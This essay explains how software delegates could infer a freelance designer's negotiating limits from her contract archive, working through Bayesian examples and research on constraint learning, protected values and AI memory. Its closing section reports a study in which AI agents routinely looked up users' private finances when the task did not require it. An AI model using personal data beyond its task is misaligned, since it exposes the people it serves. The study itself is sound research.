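Suppose one counterparty in a hundred proposes a term that crosses one of Mara's untested limits. If she negotiates with ten clients a year, she has about a 10% chance of meeting such a term. If her delegate contacts 300 potential clients, the chance is 95%. Mara would also recognise the problem when she saw it, while her delegate could rely only on the prior.

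Principals also unknowingly filter the offers they receive. Mara ignores odd enquiries, works mostly with clients who come recommended and always uses the same contract. A delegate that answers every message removes that filter. The counterparty may also have an AI agent, which can propose twenty unusual combinations of terms with almost no effort.

Some terms are too new to appear in old records. Ten years ago, no client would have asked Mara for permission to train an image-generating model on her designs, so an archive from that time has no record of her accepting or refusing such a request, however many contracts it holds.

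Bargaining also tends to push deals towards untested terms. A delegate that has inferred that Mara refuses exclusivity and dislikes late payment will look for something else to concede. If its model of her includes no objection to the client using her name in advertising, the delegate will treat that as a concession she won't mind. The better the delegate is at trading seemingly minor concessions for money, the more often it will give away things that seem minor only because no client ever asked for them.

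### Choosing the most informative next case

Instead of waiting for chance to provide a test, software can look for one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, published in December 2025, does this for robots. The method works in rounds:

1. Fit a model to the places where existing demonstrations press against the unknown constraint. The model, called a Gaussian process, gives both an estimate and a level of uncertainty for every point.
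2. Draw several plausible constraints from the model.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the best route between them would probably press against the real constraint near that point.
5. Obtain a demonstration of that journey, add it to the data and repeat.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. In a simulation of a four-rotor drone, their method correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 points, compared with 94.2% for random choice. For three constraints on a simulated wheeled robot, it classified at least 99.5% correctly, while random choice ranged from 94.9% to 99.1%. Both methods were right about most of the space inside the obstacles, and theirs improved accuracy mainly near the edges. A robot arm gave similar results in simulation and on real hardware, though the researchers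 did not report accuracy figures for it.

For a principal, the equivalent of a new journey is a new offer. The best offer to try is one whose answer the software can't predict and whose possible answers point to different limits. For Mara's lowest fee, that means a price near the middle of the range, about $4,950. If each answer halves the range, four answers would narrow it from $900 wide to about $56 wide. For the client who always wants exclusivity and copyright together, the most useful offer contains only one of them.

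The offer also has to be tempting. If Mara turned down her usual $6,000 after 90 days, the probability of a limit on late payment would rise from 5% to only 5.5%. If $12,000 after 90 days had 20 times the weight of plain terms and she turned it down, the probability would rise to about 53%.

The robot's demonstrator actually makes the journey, while Mara would be answering a question about an imaginary client. She might turn down an imaginary $12,000 on principle but accept a real offer of the same amount. A delegate could get better evidence by asking a real client what they would pay for exclusivity and passing the answer to Mara for a decision. But the client may take the question as a sign that exclusivity is negotiable, which could weaken her position if she refuses it.

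Each question also takes up some of the principal's time, so the delegate has to decide when asking is worthwhile, which a later section discusses. The most uncertain limit may not be the best one to ask about if clients almost never propose crossing it. Software that chooses questions from a list of candidate limits will never ask about a limit missing from the list. An occasional open question, such as "Is there anything in this draft you would never sign?", may reveal such a limit.

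## Refusals forced by circumstance

Each of Mara's five refusals counted as a test of a limit on exclusivity because she seemed free to accept. But suppose she had borrowed money to set up her studio, and the loan contract barred her from working exclusively for any client until she repaid the loan. She would then have refused all five offers whatever she thought of exclusivity, and none of the refusals would have tested a personal limit.

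Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that the usual inference fails when nobody knows which options a person had. If there was only one, the choice is no evidence of what the person prefers. They studied how households chose the deductible on their car insurance, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. To explain the choices of more than three in four households, they had to assume that the household chose from only some of the available deductibles. The insurer may have quoted only a few, or the household may have been unable to afford a high deductible or the premium on a low one.

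The method assumes only that each person had at least a certain number of options. If at least two of three packages were open, the one the person chose must be the best or second best of the three. Under the assumed rewards, plain terms are Mara's second-best package. On this very cautious reading, all five of her deals are consistent with her having no limit. To say anything more definite, we need to know what restricted her and when.

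### Where restrictions come from

An outside restriction usually leaves a trace in a business archive, though often not in the refusal letter. The traces below are suggestions, since there seems to be no published test of how reliably software can find them.

| Source | Effect on the principal's options | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Bans or requires a term for everyone in the trade | Letters that cite a rule; refusals that begin when the rule took effect |
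| Contract with a lender or earlier client | Bans a term until a certain date | A signed copy; requests for consent; refusals that start and stop with the contract |
| Cash shortage | Makes it impossible to wait for payment or cover costs in advance | Overdue bills; overdraft notices; refusals that cluster in lean months |
| Employer's policy | Bans a term or requires approval | Requests for sign-off; similar refusals by colleagues |
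| Weak alternatives | Makes walking away very costly | Few other enquiries at the time; unusually poor terms in signed deals |
| Counterparty's fixed terms | Leaves a single package, or ties two terms together | A standard contract with no edits; replies such as "we can't change this" |

Mistaking a legal ban for a personal limit does little harm while the law stays the same, because the law usually binds the delegate's deals too. The mistake matters more with a loan clause, which ends when the loan is repaid. An employer's policy is the principal's own limit if the delegate represents the firm. But if the delegate represents an employee selling designs privately, the policy is an outside restriction that may stop applying to the employee after a job change.

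A restriction that the principal mentions to a counterparty needs separate evidence, because claiming to be restricted can win a negotiator better terms. *I can't pay more versus it's not worth more* reports four studies of the reasons buyers give when they ask for a lower price. Buyers who cited their own limited resources got better counteroffers and more trust than buyers who criticised the item, apparently because sellers took the claim as a sign of the buyer's limit. So if Mara tells a client "my bank won't allow it", she may be describing her loan or using a polite excuse. The loan contract is much better evidence of what the bank allows.

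Whoever reads the archive may also be too quick to explain a refusal by the principal's character, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) presents a way to test language models for it. The test describes a controversial action, casts the model as either the person acting or an observer, and checks whether the model blames circumstances in the first role and character in the second. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that larger models tended to explain people's successes and failures by internal causes, such as ability or effort, while smaller ones relied more on external causes. Neither study looked at refusals in a negotiation, but it seems safer to have a language model search for loan contracts and overdue bills than to ask it why Mara refused.

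### Mara's loan

Suppose that, before seeing any records, we assume a 5% chance that Mara has a personal limit on exclusivity and an independent 5% chance that she has a loan clause banning it. For simplicity, we apply the earlier 5% lapse rate to both. Five plain deals are then about 151 times as likely if she has the limit, the clause or both as if she has neither.

| Explanation | Prior | After five refusals during the loan | After one more refusal, once she has repaid it |
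|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Personal limit only | 4.75% | 45.9% | 68.2% |
| Loan clause only | 4.75% | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| Both | 0.25% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Adding the two rows that include a personal limit gives a probability of about 48% that Mara has one after the five refusals, compared with 89% when we ignored the loan. Fifty more refusals during the loan would raise this only to 51%. They would make it almost certain that something prevented Mara from accepting exclusivity, but they are equally likely whether the cause was the loan or a personal limit.

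Once she has repaid the loan, the clause can no longer affect her choices. If another client offered the same three packages and she picked plain terms again, the probability that she has a personal limit would rise to about 72%. Two more refusals like that would bring it to 95%. If she accepted exclusivity instead, it would fall to about 4%, and the probability that the loan contract contained a ban would rise to 85%.

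Reading the loan contract would be quicker. If it contains no ban, the probability of a personal limit returns to 89%. If it does contain one, the five refusals are no evidence of her own attitude, and the probability returns to the prior of 5%. But if Mara took out the loan after her third deal, the first three refusals still count in full, and the probability is 52%.

The constraint-learning algorithm that Chou and colleagues published in 2018 takes known constraints as input and infers only the unknown ones. In Mara's table, this means removing exclusivity from the available packages in every row where the loan clause applied.

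The software should do this before it estimates her rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a reward learned while ignoring safety constraints may not carry over when the constraints change. If the software ignored the loan and concluded that Mara disliked exclusivity, her delegate would keep turning it down even after she repaid the loan.

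Some clauses restrict people less than they appear to. If Mara's lender routinely consented when borrowers asked, she could have accepted the exclusive deals with one extra email. The fact that she never asked would then be some evidence of her own reluctance, though she may not have known the lender would agree.

### Acceptances forced by need

Circumstances can also push a principal into a deal that hides a real limit. Suppose Mara's rent was two months overdue, she had no other work, and she signed a client's standard, non-negotiable exclusive contract. Like the sixth deal in the earlier example, this contract would lower the probability of a limit on exclusivity from 89% to 28%.

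That drop seems too large. The prospect of losing her studio persuaded Mara, and in an ordinary month she might still refuse any premium a client could offer. The software could use a lapse rate higher than 5% for periods of hardship. At 50%, the exclusive contract only halves the odds that she has a limit, and the probability falls to 80%.

Someone who wanted to defend a candidate limit could abuse this allowance to excuse every deal that crossed it, since almost anyone has some financial worry in a given month. One safeguard is to choose the months of hardship from bank records before anyone looks at what Mara signed in them, though the 50% would still be a guess.

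Fixed terms cause a similar problem even when the principal isn't desperate. If a large client uses the same contract for every designer, Mara's signature shows only that she preferred the whole contract to no deal, not that she would have agreed to each clause if she could have negotiated them separately. But her signature is evidence that she has no strict limit that the contract crosses, because she would have turned down a contract with a term she wouldn't accept at any price.

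### When failure becomes unavoidable

What a person is able to do also affects the constraints inferred from their behavior, even if they act perfectly and nobody else restricts them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree.

The true constraint covers only the place where the tree stands. But a car moving fast near the tree may be unable to stop or turn in time. A careful driver never gets into that situation, so a constraint learner will infer that the situation itself is forbidden. Engineers use the term *backward reachable tube* for the full set of positions, speeds and directions from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure itself.

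Qadri and colleagues prove that perfect demonstrations can't reveal whether a driver is avoiding the tree or the whole tube. The argument has two steps:

1. A driver who successfully avoids the tree must also avoid the tube, because entering it would eventually lead to a crash.
2. A driver who avoids the tube also avoids the tree, because the tree is inside the tube.

The two rules therefore allow the same successful plans and have the same best plan. More demonstrations by the same driver in the same car cannot show which rule applies.

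The researchers then show that an ideal learner recovers the tube. The learner first trains a simulated driver with no constraints, who visits each possible state at least occasionally. It then compares those visits with the expert's. If the expert's journeys cover every state outside the tube and none inside it, a perfect classifier marks exactly the tube as forbidden. A real expert is unlikely to cover every state outside the tube, but demonstrations of many different journeys come closer.

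To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving around a circular obstacle. The more agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate about twice as much as the other. An expert made roughly 200 journeys with different starting points and goals. The researchers inferred constraints from these journeys using the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, and computed the true tubes separately.

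The inferred constraints resembled the tubes, with some errors where the journeys left gaps. The less agile car had a larger tube and inferred constraint, even though the obstacle was the same. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that because earlier research commonly used agile systems, constraint learning appeared to always recover the true constraint.

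The result complicates a claimed advantage of constraints over penalties. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a learned constraint keeps a state off limits regardless of the rewards or how the system moves. But if the constraint came from a clumsy car, a more agile one will avoid positions from which it could easily escape. Even a moderately agile car's constraint can make a clumsy car too cautious, because the clumsy car must avoid both the region the constraint forbids and every position from which it couldn't help entering that region. Qadri and colleagues derive these consequences from the theory and do not measure them in the driving experiment.

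Inferred constraints can also be too wide when the expert avoids something for a reason unrelated to safety. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) build on the theory to design safety filters for simulated robots and a drone. They acknowledge that if the expert departs from the assumed plan while in safe territory, their method will treat the safe states the expert skipped as forbidden.

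### A negotiation analogy

Nobody appears to have tested whether the same thing happens with negotiation records, so this is only an analogy. Suppose Mara finds it very hard to go back on anything she has said. She has learned that if she tells a client "I might consider exclusivity", she will eventually give in and sign, so she refuses to discuss it at all.

Mara's real limit is on signing an exclusive contract, but software that studied every step of her negotiations might infer a limit on discussing one. A delegate doesn't share her embarrassment about backing out, so it could discuss exclusivity. It could ask what the client hopes to gain, learn that the client only wants to keep her away from one competitor, and offer a narrower promise that she would accept. A delegate that followed the inferred limit would refuse to discuss exclusivity and miss that option.

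Low savings can also force a refusal. If Mara has $6,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month, she can wait about two months to be paid. To be sure of covering her rent, she turns down well-paid jobs that pay after 90 days. The software infers that she won't accept late payment. A year later she has $12,000 and can wait four months, so the inferred limit is out of date, even though she is just as determined to pay her rent on time.

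The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Mara can refuse to sign until the last moment, while a car may be physically unable to avoid a tree. An early concession makes her more likely to give in but doesn't make it certain, so the boundary of what she avoids will be less sharp than in the driving experiment.

A delegate may also be worse than its principal at backing out of things it has discussed. An experienced principal might discuss exclusivity with every client and always withdraw gracefully. If a delegate did the same, a determined counterparty might hold it to a casual remark. The limit on signing exclusivity deals would still be correct, but the delegate would need to work out for itself which earlier concessions it could take back.

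Candidate limits that refer only to terms in the final contract, like those on Mara's list, avoid part of this problem. Qadri and colleagues make a similar suggestion for robots, which is to learn constraints from features that don't depend on how a particular robot moves. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints as logical rules, which a robot arm used to insert a peg into holes tilted at angles it had not encountered. This is somewhat encouraging, but the rules carried over only to new holes, and a delegate needs limits that carry over from one negotiator to another.

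### Records from varied circumstances

If every record comes from the same circumstances, the natural remedy is to look for records from different ones. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all of them forbid. They leave testing this to future work.

Inferring limits separately from different periods would need care with a small archive. Suppose we did this for Mara's records during the loan and after it, and kept only the limits that appeared in both. If no client offered her exclusivity after the loan, the later records would show no sign of a limit on exclusivity, and we would wrongly drop that limit. It's better to score all her decisions together and note which restrictions applied to each one.

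An experiment by Kim and colleagues also supports pooling the evidence. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. An expert demonstrated ten different journeys that respected the walls. A network trained on a single journey inferred walls that didn't exist, which would have blocked more than half of the ten journeys. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten journeys recovered the maze approximately.

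This works because the goals vary while the walls and the rules of movement stay the same. If the loan applied throughout, comparing Mara's deals with different clients would not distinguish her personal limits from the loan's ban, because the ban would be present in every deal, just as the walls are present in every journey.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) discusses a similar problem with rewards. Some differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour in a fixed environment, so no amount of data from that environment can reveal them. Earlier theory shows that demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The paper adds a method for choosing which environment to use next. This method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations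 than the alternatives tested.

The software can look first at the decisions Mara made shortly before and after each change in her circumstances. We can't arrange these changes to improve the data, but they happen anyway. We learned more about her personal limit from one refusal after she repaid her loan than from fifty extra refusals during the loan.

These comparisons may help human reviewers too. In *How barriers become invisible* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2024), 133 children aged 5 to 12 watched story characters choose toys. In one version, a small girl took a toy from a low shelf because she couldn't reach the other one. Children who saw three characters in this position became less likely to recognise that the girl's choice didn't show which toy she preferred. Children who had first seen two characters choose freely were better at recognising this. Adults reviewing contracts might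 react differently, but showing them decisions from both periods side by side would be easy.

Other things may change at the same time as the restriction. After repaying her loan, Mara may need extra income less, so the same premium for exclusivity tempts her less. If the premium's weight falls from 2 to 1, one refusal after repayment raises the probability of a personal limit to 64% instead of 72%. She may also keep refusing out of habit, or because nobody has removed the loan paragraph from her standard reply.

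### Changed circumstances and changed minds

To make such comparisons, the software needs to record when each restriction began and ended. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with a useful format. The system stores each belief about a user with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and a status that shows whether it is active, replaced by a later preference, or withdrawn by the user. Mara's loan could have an entry with the clause, the clients it affected, the dates, and the status "ended". The entry stays in the archive because the software still needs it to interpret her earlier refusals.

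The software also has to notice when the restriction ends. Mara might email her bookkeeper that "the last loan payment went out today" without mentioning exclusivity. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 400 scenarios in which new information undermines an older belief without explicitly contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

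The best existing model that Chao and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly 55.2% of the time overall. In the harder scenarios, where a change in one fact undermined a belief about something else, it recognised the outdated belief 69% of the time when asked directly, but objected only 14% of the time when the question assumed the belief was still true. Newer models may do better. The researchers also built a prototype that checks related memories whenever new information arrives. It scored 68% using GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. A delegate could use the same approach by linking each candidate limit to the restrictions that might explain it, then recalculating the limit's probability when one of those restrictions ends.

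Mara may also change her mind without any change in her circumstances. A simple response is to give older records less weight. If a refusal loses half its weight every two years, five refusals from four years ago each count a quarter as much as a new one. Together they multiply the odds of a limit by about 3.5 instead of 151, and the probability of a limit drops from 89% to 16%.

That may be too harsh, since a four-year-old refusal is still good evidence of what she refused four years ago. We could instead estimate how likely she is to have changed her mind since. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that her attitude changes so much that we should go back to the prior. The probability of a limit after four years is then 73%. The yearly rate is another guess, and one rate won't suit every limit. A moral objection to tobacco advertising may last for decades, while a minimum fee may be out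 of date within a year.

Current memory systems also have trouble with this. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five of them on simulated histories covering 15 months, and none could both keep the facts that stayed true and replace those that changed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory systems struggled to adapt when simulated users changed their preferences. A system that stored notes in files was more accurate than one with no memory, but it applied preferences where they didn't belong. With Mara, such a system might apply a rule about agencies to a charity.

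People can also answer the same question differently without having changed their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that participants changed their answers to a repeated controversial moral scenario about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Answers about contract terms may be more or less consistent than that. If Mara accepts exclusivity once after years of refusing it, her delegate should lower the probability it assigns to that limit, but wait for more evidence before recording that she has dropped it.

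## Absolute limit or high price

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that Mara either would never sign an exclusive contract or has no objection to one. But she may strongly dislike exclusivity and still agree to it for enough money. Her refusals would then mean "not for that sum", and a delegate that reads them as "never" will turn down offers she would have been glad to take. The opposite mistake is to assume that she would agree for enough money when she would refuse any sum.

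### What five refusals can show

Suppose all five clients offered Mara $7,500 for an exclusive contract, compared with her usual $6,000, and her dislike of exclusivity subtracts a penalty of 3 from its reward. The penalty cuts the weight of exclusivity from 2 to 0.1. The three weights then total 1.2, so she picks plain terms 83% of the time, compared with 91% under an absolute limit. Each refusal is therefore only 1.09 times as likely under the limit as under the penalty, and all five together are 1.5 times as likely.

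If a sixth client made an exclusive offer 100 times as attractive, its weight after the penalty would rise from 0.1 to 10. Mara would then choose plain terms only 9% of the time under the penalty, but 91% of the time under the limit. A single refusal of the exclusive offer would therefore favour the limit by 10 to 1, which is as much evidence as about 27 refusals at $7,500.

The dollar amount of this offer depends on how much Mara values money. If each extra $1,000 adds 1 to the reward, the sixth client has to offer about $12,100. The table shows the results if we give the penalty a probability of 20% and the absolute limit 5% before seeing any records.

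| Explanation | Prior | After five refusals at $7,500 | After one more at $12,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 75% | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| Penalty of 3 | 20% | 70.5% | 20.4% |
| Absolute limit | 5% | 27.2% | 79.6% |

Based on the same five refusals, the probability that Mara has a limit is 90% if we leave out the possibility of a penalty and 27% if we include it. The difference between these estimates has little effect on what we expect her to do with another $7,500 offer, because there is a 98% chance that she has either the limit or the penalty and she would probably refuse either way, but it matters a lot if the next client offers $12,100.

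No refusal, even one at $12,100, can establish that Mara would refuse at any price, because she might accept a higher fee. With a penalty of 7.6 instead of 3, she would be more likely to refuse than accept any fee below about $14,400. All six refusals together favour an absolute limit over that penalty by only 1.1 to 1.

If the software overestimates how much Mara values extra money, it can also mistake a high price for an absolute limit. Suppose an extra $1,000 adds only 0.2 to her reward, perhaps because she already has plenty of work. Her refusal of the extra $4,600 then favours the limit over the original penalty by about 1.2 to 1, but software that still assumes a value of 1 will calculate 10 to 1. If the software instead underestimates how much she needs the money, it will treat a refusal of money she badly needed as an ordinary dislike.

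### Limits, budgets and prices

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes the reward is known and treats a constraint as a budget. If the budget is 3 units of energy, for example, some journeys may use more than 3 as long as the average does not.

The method learns such a budget by alternating between two steps. It finds the behaviour that earns the most within the current budget, then raises the cost of that behaviour while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. Eventually, behaviour that earns more than the expert's exceeds the budget. In four simple simulated tasks, the learned constraints had a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the earlier neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

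If the expert performs poorly, the researchers expect their method to learn constraints that make that performance look optimal. Similarly, if a designer undercharges out of shyness, a system that learns from their past deals could infer a limit they don't have.

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) question whether constraints need their own learning methods. Earlier methods solved three nested optimisation problems. The paper presents a simpler version that performed as well as or better than earlier work on a collection of control tasks.

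A short argument shows why learning a constraint from a single task can reduce to learning a reward. Under fairly general conditions, someone who earns as much as possible within a budget behaves like someone who maximises:

reward − λ × cost

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The cost's scale is unknown, so the learner can combine λ and the cost into a single penalty and estimate that. An absolute limit is the extreme case, in which λ is so large that no offer can outweigh the penalty.

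The three models make different predictions when the offers change. Suppose Mara either has an absolute limit, allows herself one exclusive contract in twelve, or has the penalty of 3. If all her clients offer the same fee for exclusivity, she accepts it this often:

| Model | Exclusive contracts at $7,500 | Exclusive contracts at $12,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | 0% | 0% |
| Budget of one in twelve | 8% | 8% |
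| Penalty of 3 | 8% | 90% |

At $7,500, no number of deals could distinguish the budget from the penalty, and it would take many to distinguish either from the limit. The delegate might then have no evidence about which model applies when a client offers $12,100. To apply the budget, the delegate also has to know how many exclusive contracts Mara has already signed, including those she negotiated herself.

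### When the reward is uncertain

The software can consider a range of rewards instead of assuming an exact one. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) do this for robots in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*. They assume the demonstrator's cost function is a known formula with some unknown numbers, and that each route is close to the best among similar routes. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to look for a cost function and constraints that together explain every route.

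To find out whether a position is forbidden, the software assumes it is safe and checks whether any combination of costs and constraints can still explain the routes. If none can, the position must be forbidden. The software can prove that a position is safe in the same way, by first assuming it is forbidden. If both assumptions fit the routes, it labels the position "unsure". Chou and colleagues tested the approach on a robot arm with seven joints and on a four-rotor drone, and report that it outperformed earlier methods that required the exact cost.

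Applying this to Mara would mean checking whether any plausible reward could explain her refusals without assuming an absolute limit. If the penalty for exclusivity can be any size, some reward always will, and the software will return "unsure" however much money she turns down. If we assume that no designer's dislike of exclusivity is worth more than $10,000, then refusing an exclusive offer that pays over $10,000 more than plain terms would prove she has a limit. But this ceiling largely determines the answer, and it has to come from outside her archive.

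Another approach is to compare people who want different things, as Shah and colleagues did with two groups of simulated travellers. Their algorithm learned that both groups disliked water and also marked it as forbidden, although a strong enough dislike alone would have kept the travellers out of the water in that grid. The researchers warn that if the threshold for accepting a constraint is too low, the algorithm will mark squares as forbidden when the travellers merely dislike them.

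The user must also specify in advance how many types of traveller there are. To test how much this matters, Shah and colleagues ran the algorithm on 50 random datasets, assuming either one set of preferences or the correct two. With one set, 85.7% of the squares it marked as forbidden were forbidden, and it found 93.5% of all forbidden squares. With two, the figures were 86.9% and 95.5%, but results varied between datasets by far more than these differences. Modelling the preferences correctly may therefore help less than having demonstrators with different preferences.

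In a firm, a salesperson on commission and another on a fixed salary might both refuse the same clause. The one on commission had more to gain by accepting, so a shared limit is a more likely explanation than a high price. Mara works alone, so her archive doesn't contain this kind of comparison.

### What people say they would never trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call values *protected* when people resist trading them for other values, especially for money. They propose that such values come from rules about actions. People with a protected value care about whether they take part in a transaction, as well as about its consequences.

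This theory fits the definition of a limit as something a person will not agree to or do. It also avoids a problem with treating a limit as an infinite penalty, an idea that Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest may not be coherent. If signing an exclusive contract were infinitely bad for Mara, a one-in-a-million risk of signing one by mistake would be infinitely bad too, and she could never safely open a contract. A rule against knowingly signing one would still let her open contracts.

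Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people stand by their protected values when questioned. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. The students said 57% of the actions were unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to think of benefits that would justify these actions, they could about half the time, but changed their answers for only about 10% of their protected values.

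Questioning had a larger effect in another experiment, with 63 people. The share of actions they called unacceptable at any price fell from 48% to 34% for the actions they had been asked to reconsider, but barely changed for the others.

Answers also depended on how likely the harm was. In a sixth experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Some said that a given harm would be unacceptable at any probability. When the benefit was certain, these people still approved the wheat in 43% of cases if the chance of that harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 7.5% if the chance was 1 in 10.

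Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems slightly overstated, since about nine in ten of these values remained after the questioning in the first experiment. The questions also concerned imaginary public policies, and they say their results are not relevant to predicting behaviour. Still, the experiments suggest that when Mara writes "I would never sign an exclusive contract", she may be sincere without having considered every case.

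The kind of offer may matter as much as its size. Baron and Leshner sorted the counterexamples people gave for 51 protected values. In 20 cases, people would give up something for more of the same, such as one species to save several others. In only 9 would they give it up for something different. Earlier questions about such swaps may have suggested the idea to them. Still, a principal could refuse every sum of money and accept another kind of offer. For example, if Mara wants to control how people use her drawings, she might refuse to sell the copyright but give it to a museum that promises never to alter them.

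### Sacred when there is a good alternative

Negotiation researchers often describe an issue as sacred when a person says it is not negotiable. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three possibilities: the issue may really be closed to negotiation, the claim may be a tactic, or the issue may be "pseudo-sacred", meaning that the person sincerely holds the value but will trade it in some circumstances.

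Researchers tested the effect of circumstances with 212 business students, who negotiated in pairs over a forest. One student represented a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that held the land sacred. Before the talks, some pairs wrote passionately about their principles, while others outlined their approach. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. Some pairs were told they had a 25% chance of losing in court, which gave them a strong alternative to a deal. Others were told the chance was 75%.

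| Alternative to a deal | Talks that failed after writing about principles | Talks that failed after outlining an approach |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 21% | 4% |
| Weak | 0% | 8% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The students were apparently more willing to stand on principle when they had less to lose by it. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because the 21% represents only about five pairs. The students were also playing roles, and each grove was already worth 800 points on the tribe's score sheet. People defending their own land might behave differently.

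Giving way with a weak alternative also has a more sympathetic explanation. A tribe that will probably lose in court may save more of the forest by conceding one grove. Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* describes a similar case. The Lacandon Maya believe that cutting down a tree removes a star from the sky, yet they let the Mexican government harvest part of their forest. They said the deal kept as many stars in the sky as possible. The Yavapai people, by contrast, would not give up their ancestral land for a dam. Someone who saw only a record of the Lacandon deal could conclude that the trees were for sale, though the tribe may not have conceded for money.

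*Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports that some people are more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to make a gain. This is another reason to give less weight to contracts that Mara signs during hardship.

### When more money makes refusal more likely

The calculations so far assume that a higher fee makes an offer more attractive, which may be wrong for a protected value. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* covers research in which adding money to an offer made people less willing to give up something they held sacred. If Mara feels this way about exclusivity, she may take an offer of $12,100 as an insult.

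Suggesting a trade can also damage the relationship. Tenbrunsel and colleagues describe a study in which Philip Tetlock's team asked people to consider either routine transactions, such as paying someone to clean a house, or buying and selling human body parts. The second group expressed more anger, thought worse of anyone who would allow such a trade, and were more willing to cut off contact with that person. A principal might be similarly angry to discover that a delegate had haggled over something the principal refuses to trade, even if the delegate never agreed to a deal.

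If Mara's replies in the archive to requests for exclusivity get shorter and colder as the money increases, that points towards a protected value. If she answers "I'd need at least $15,000 for that", she probably has a price. A signed contract would be better evidence, because negotiators sometimes name a figure they expect the client to reject.

Calling an issue sacred can also be a ploy. Gibson notes in *Making Sense of the Sacred* that negotiators can get a better settlement by declaring some issues sacred and refusing to bargain over them. Gibson contrasts this with *Reframing Sacred Values*, in which Atran and Axelrod treat such values as real and recommend symbolic concessions when core values are at stake. A client who wants an exclusive contract because it shows commitment might instead accept a public statement that Mara is proud to work with them.

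### Pricing a strong aversion or ruling it out

The main argument for treating a strong aversion as a high price is that people sometimes give way, and a delegate that never does will lose good deals. In the forest negotiation, among pairs with a strong alternative, those who wrote about their principles had joint outcomes about 7% lower than the others. An inferred limit can also go uncorrected, because if the delegate rejects every exclusive offer without telling Mara, she never gets a chance to accept one. And when every available package crosses some inferred limit, prices let the delegate work out which is the least bad instead of having to walk away.

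By contrast, Chou and colleagues argue that penalties can "soften" a constraint and allow violations, so they prefer constraints where safety is critical. This problem is worse for a delegate, because it has to estimate the penalty from a record that may contain only refusals. Such a record can show that a price would have to be high, but not how high. If the delegate estimates prices for a dozen terms that Mara dislikes, it will set some too low, and counterparties will find those terms easiest to buy.

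The case for an absolute limit seems stronger as long as the archive contains only refusals. A signed contract that crosses the supposed limit weakens that case, provided Mara wasn't desperate at the time, because it shows a price she accepted.

Until then, the most accurate entry for exclusivity is "no known price". Next to it, the software can record the highest offer Mara has refused, what it included besides money, and how much other work she had at the time. After the sixth client, the highest refused offer would be $12,100. Entering "never" or "$14,400" instead of "no known price" would be a guess.

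## What mining the records costs in privacy

To find out why Mara refused exclusivity, the software had to look through her loan contract, her unpaid bills and her messages to her bookkeeper. This exposes facts about her that the negotiation doesn't require, and the software may act on them against her wishes. The clients, colleagues and lawyers who wrote to her lose some privacy too. A counterparty who gets hold of the finished list of limits can use it against her.

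### What the delegate learns beyond the task

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials to see how AI agents use personal information when they make recommendations. Agents running on 13 models recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Each agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and returned five. The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two levels, such as wealthy or struggling, and the users covered every combination.

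The users made the same requests and gave no hint of their income. In some trials the agent could look up a profile with an entry for each attribute, and in others it could read an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. It didn't have to use either, but when the whole profile was available, 12 of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of trials, and six did so every time.

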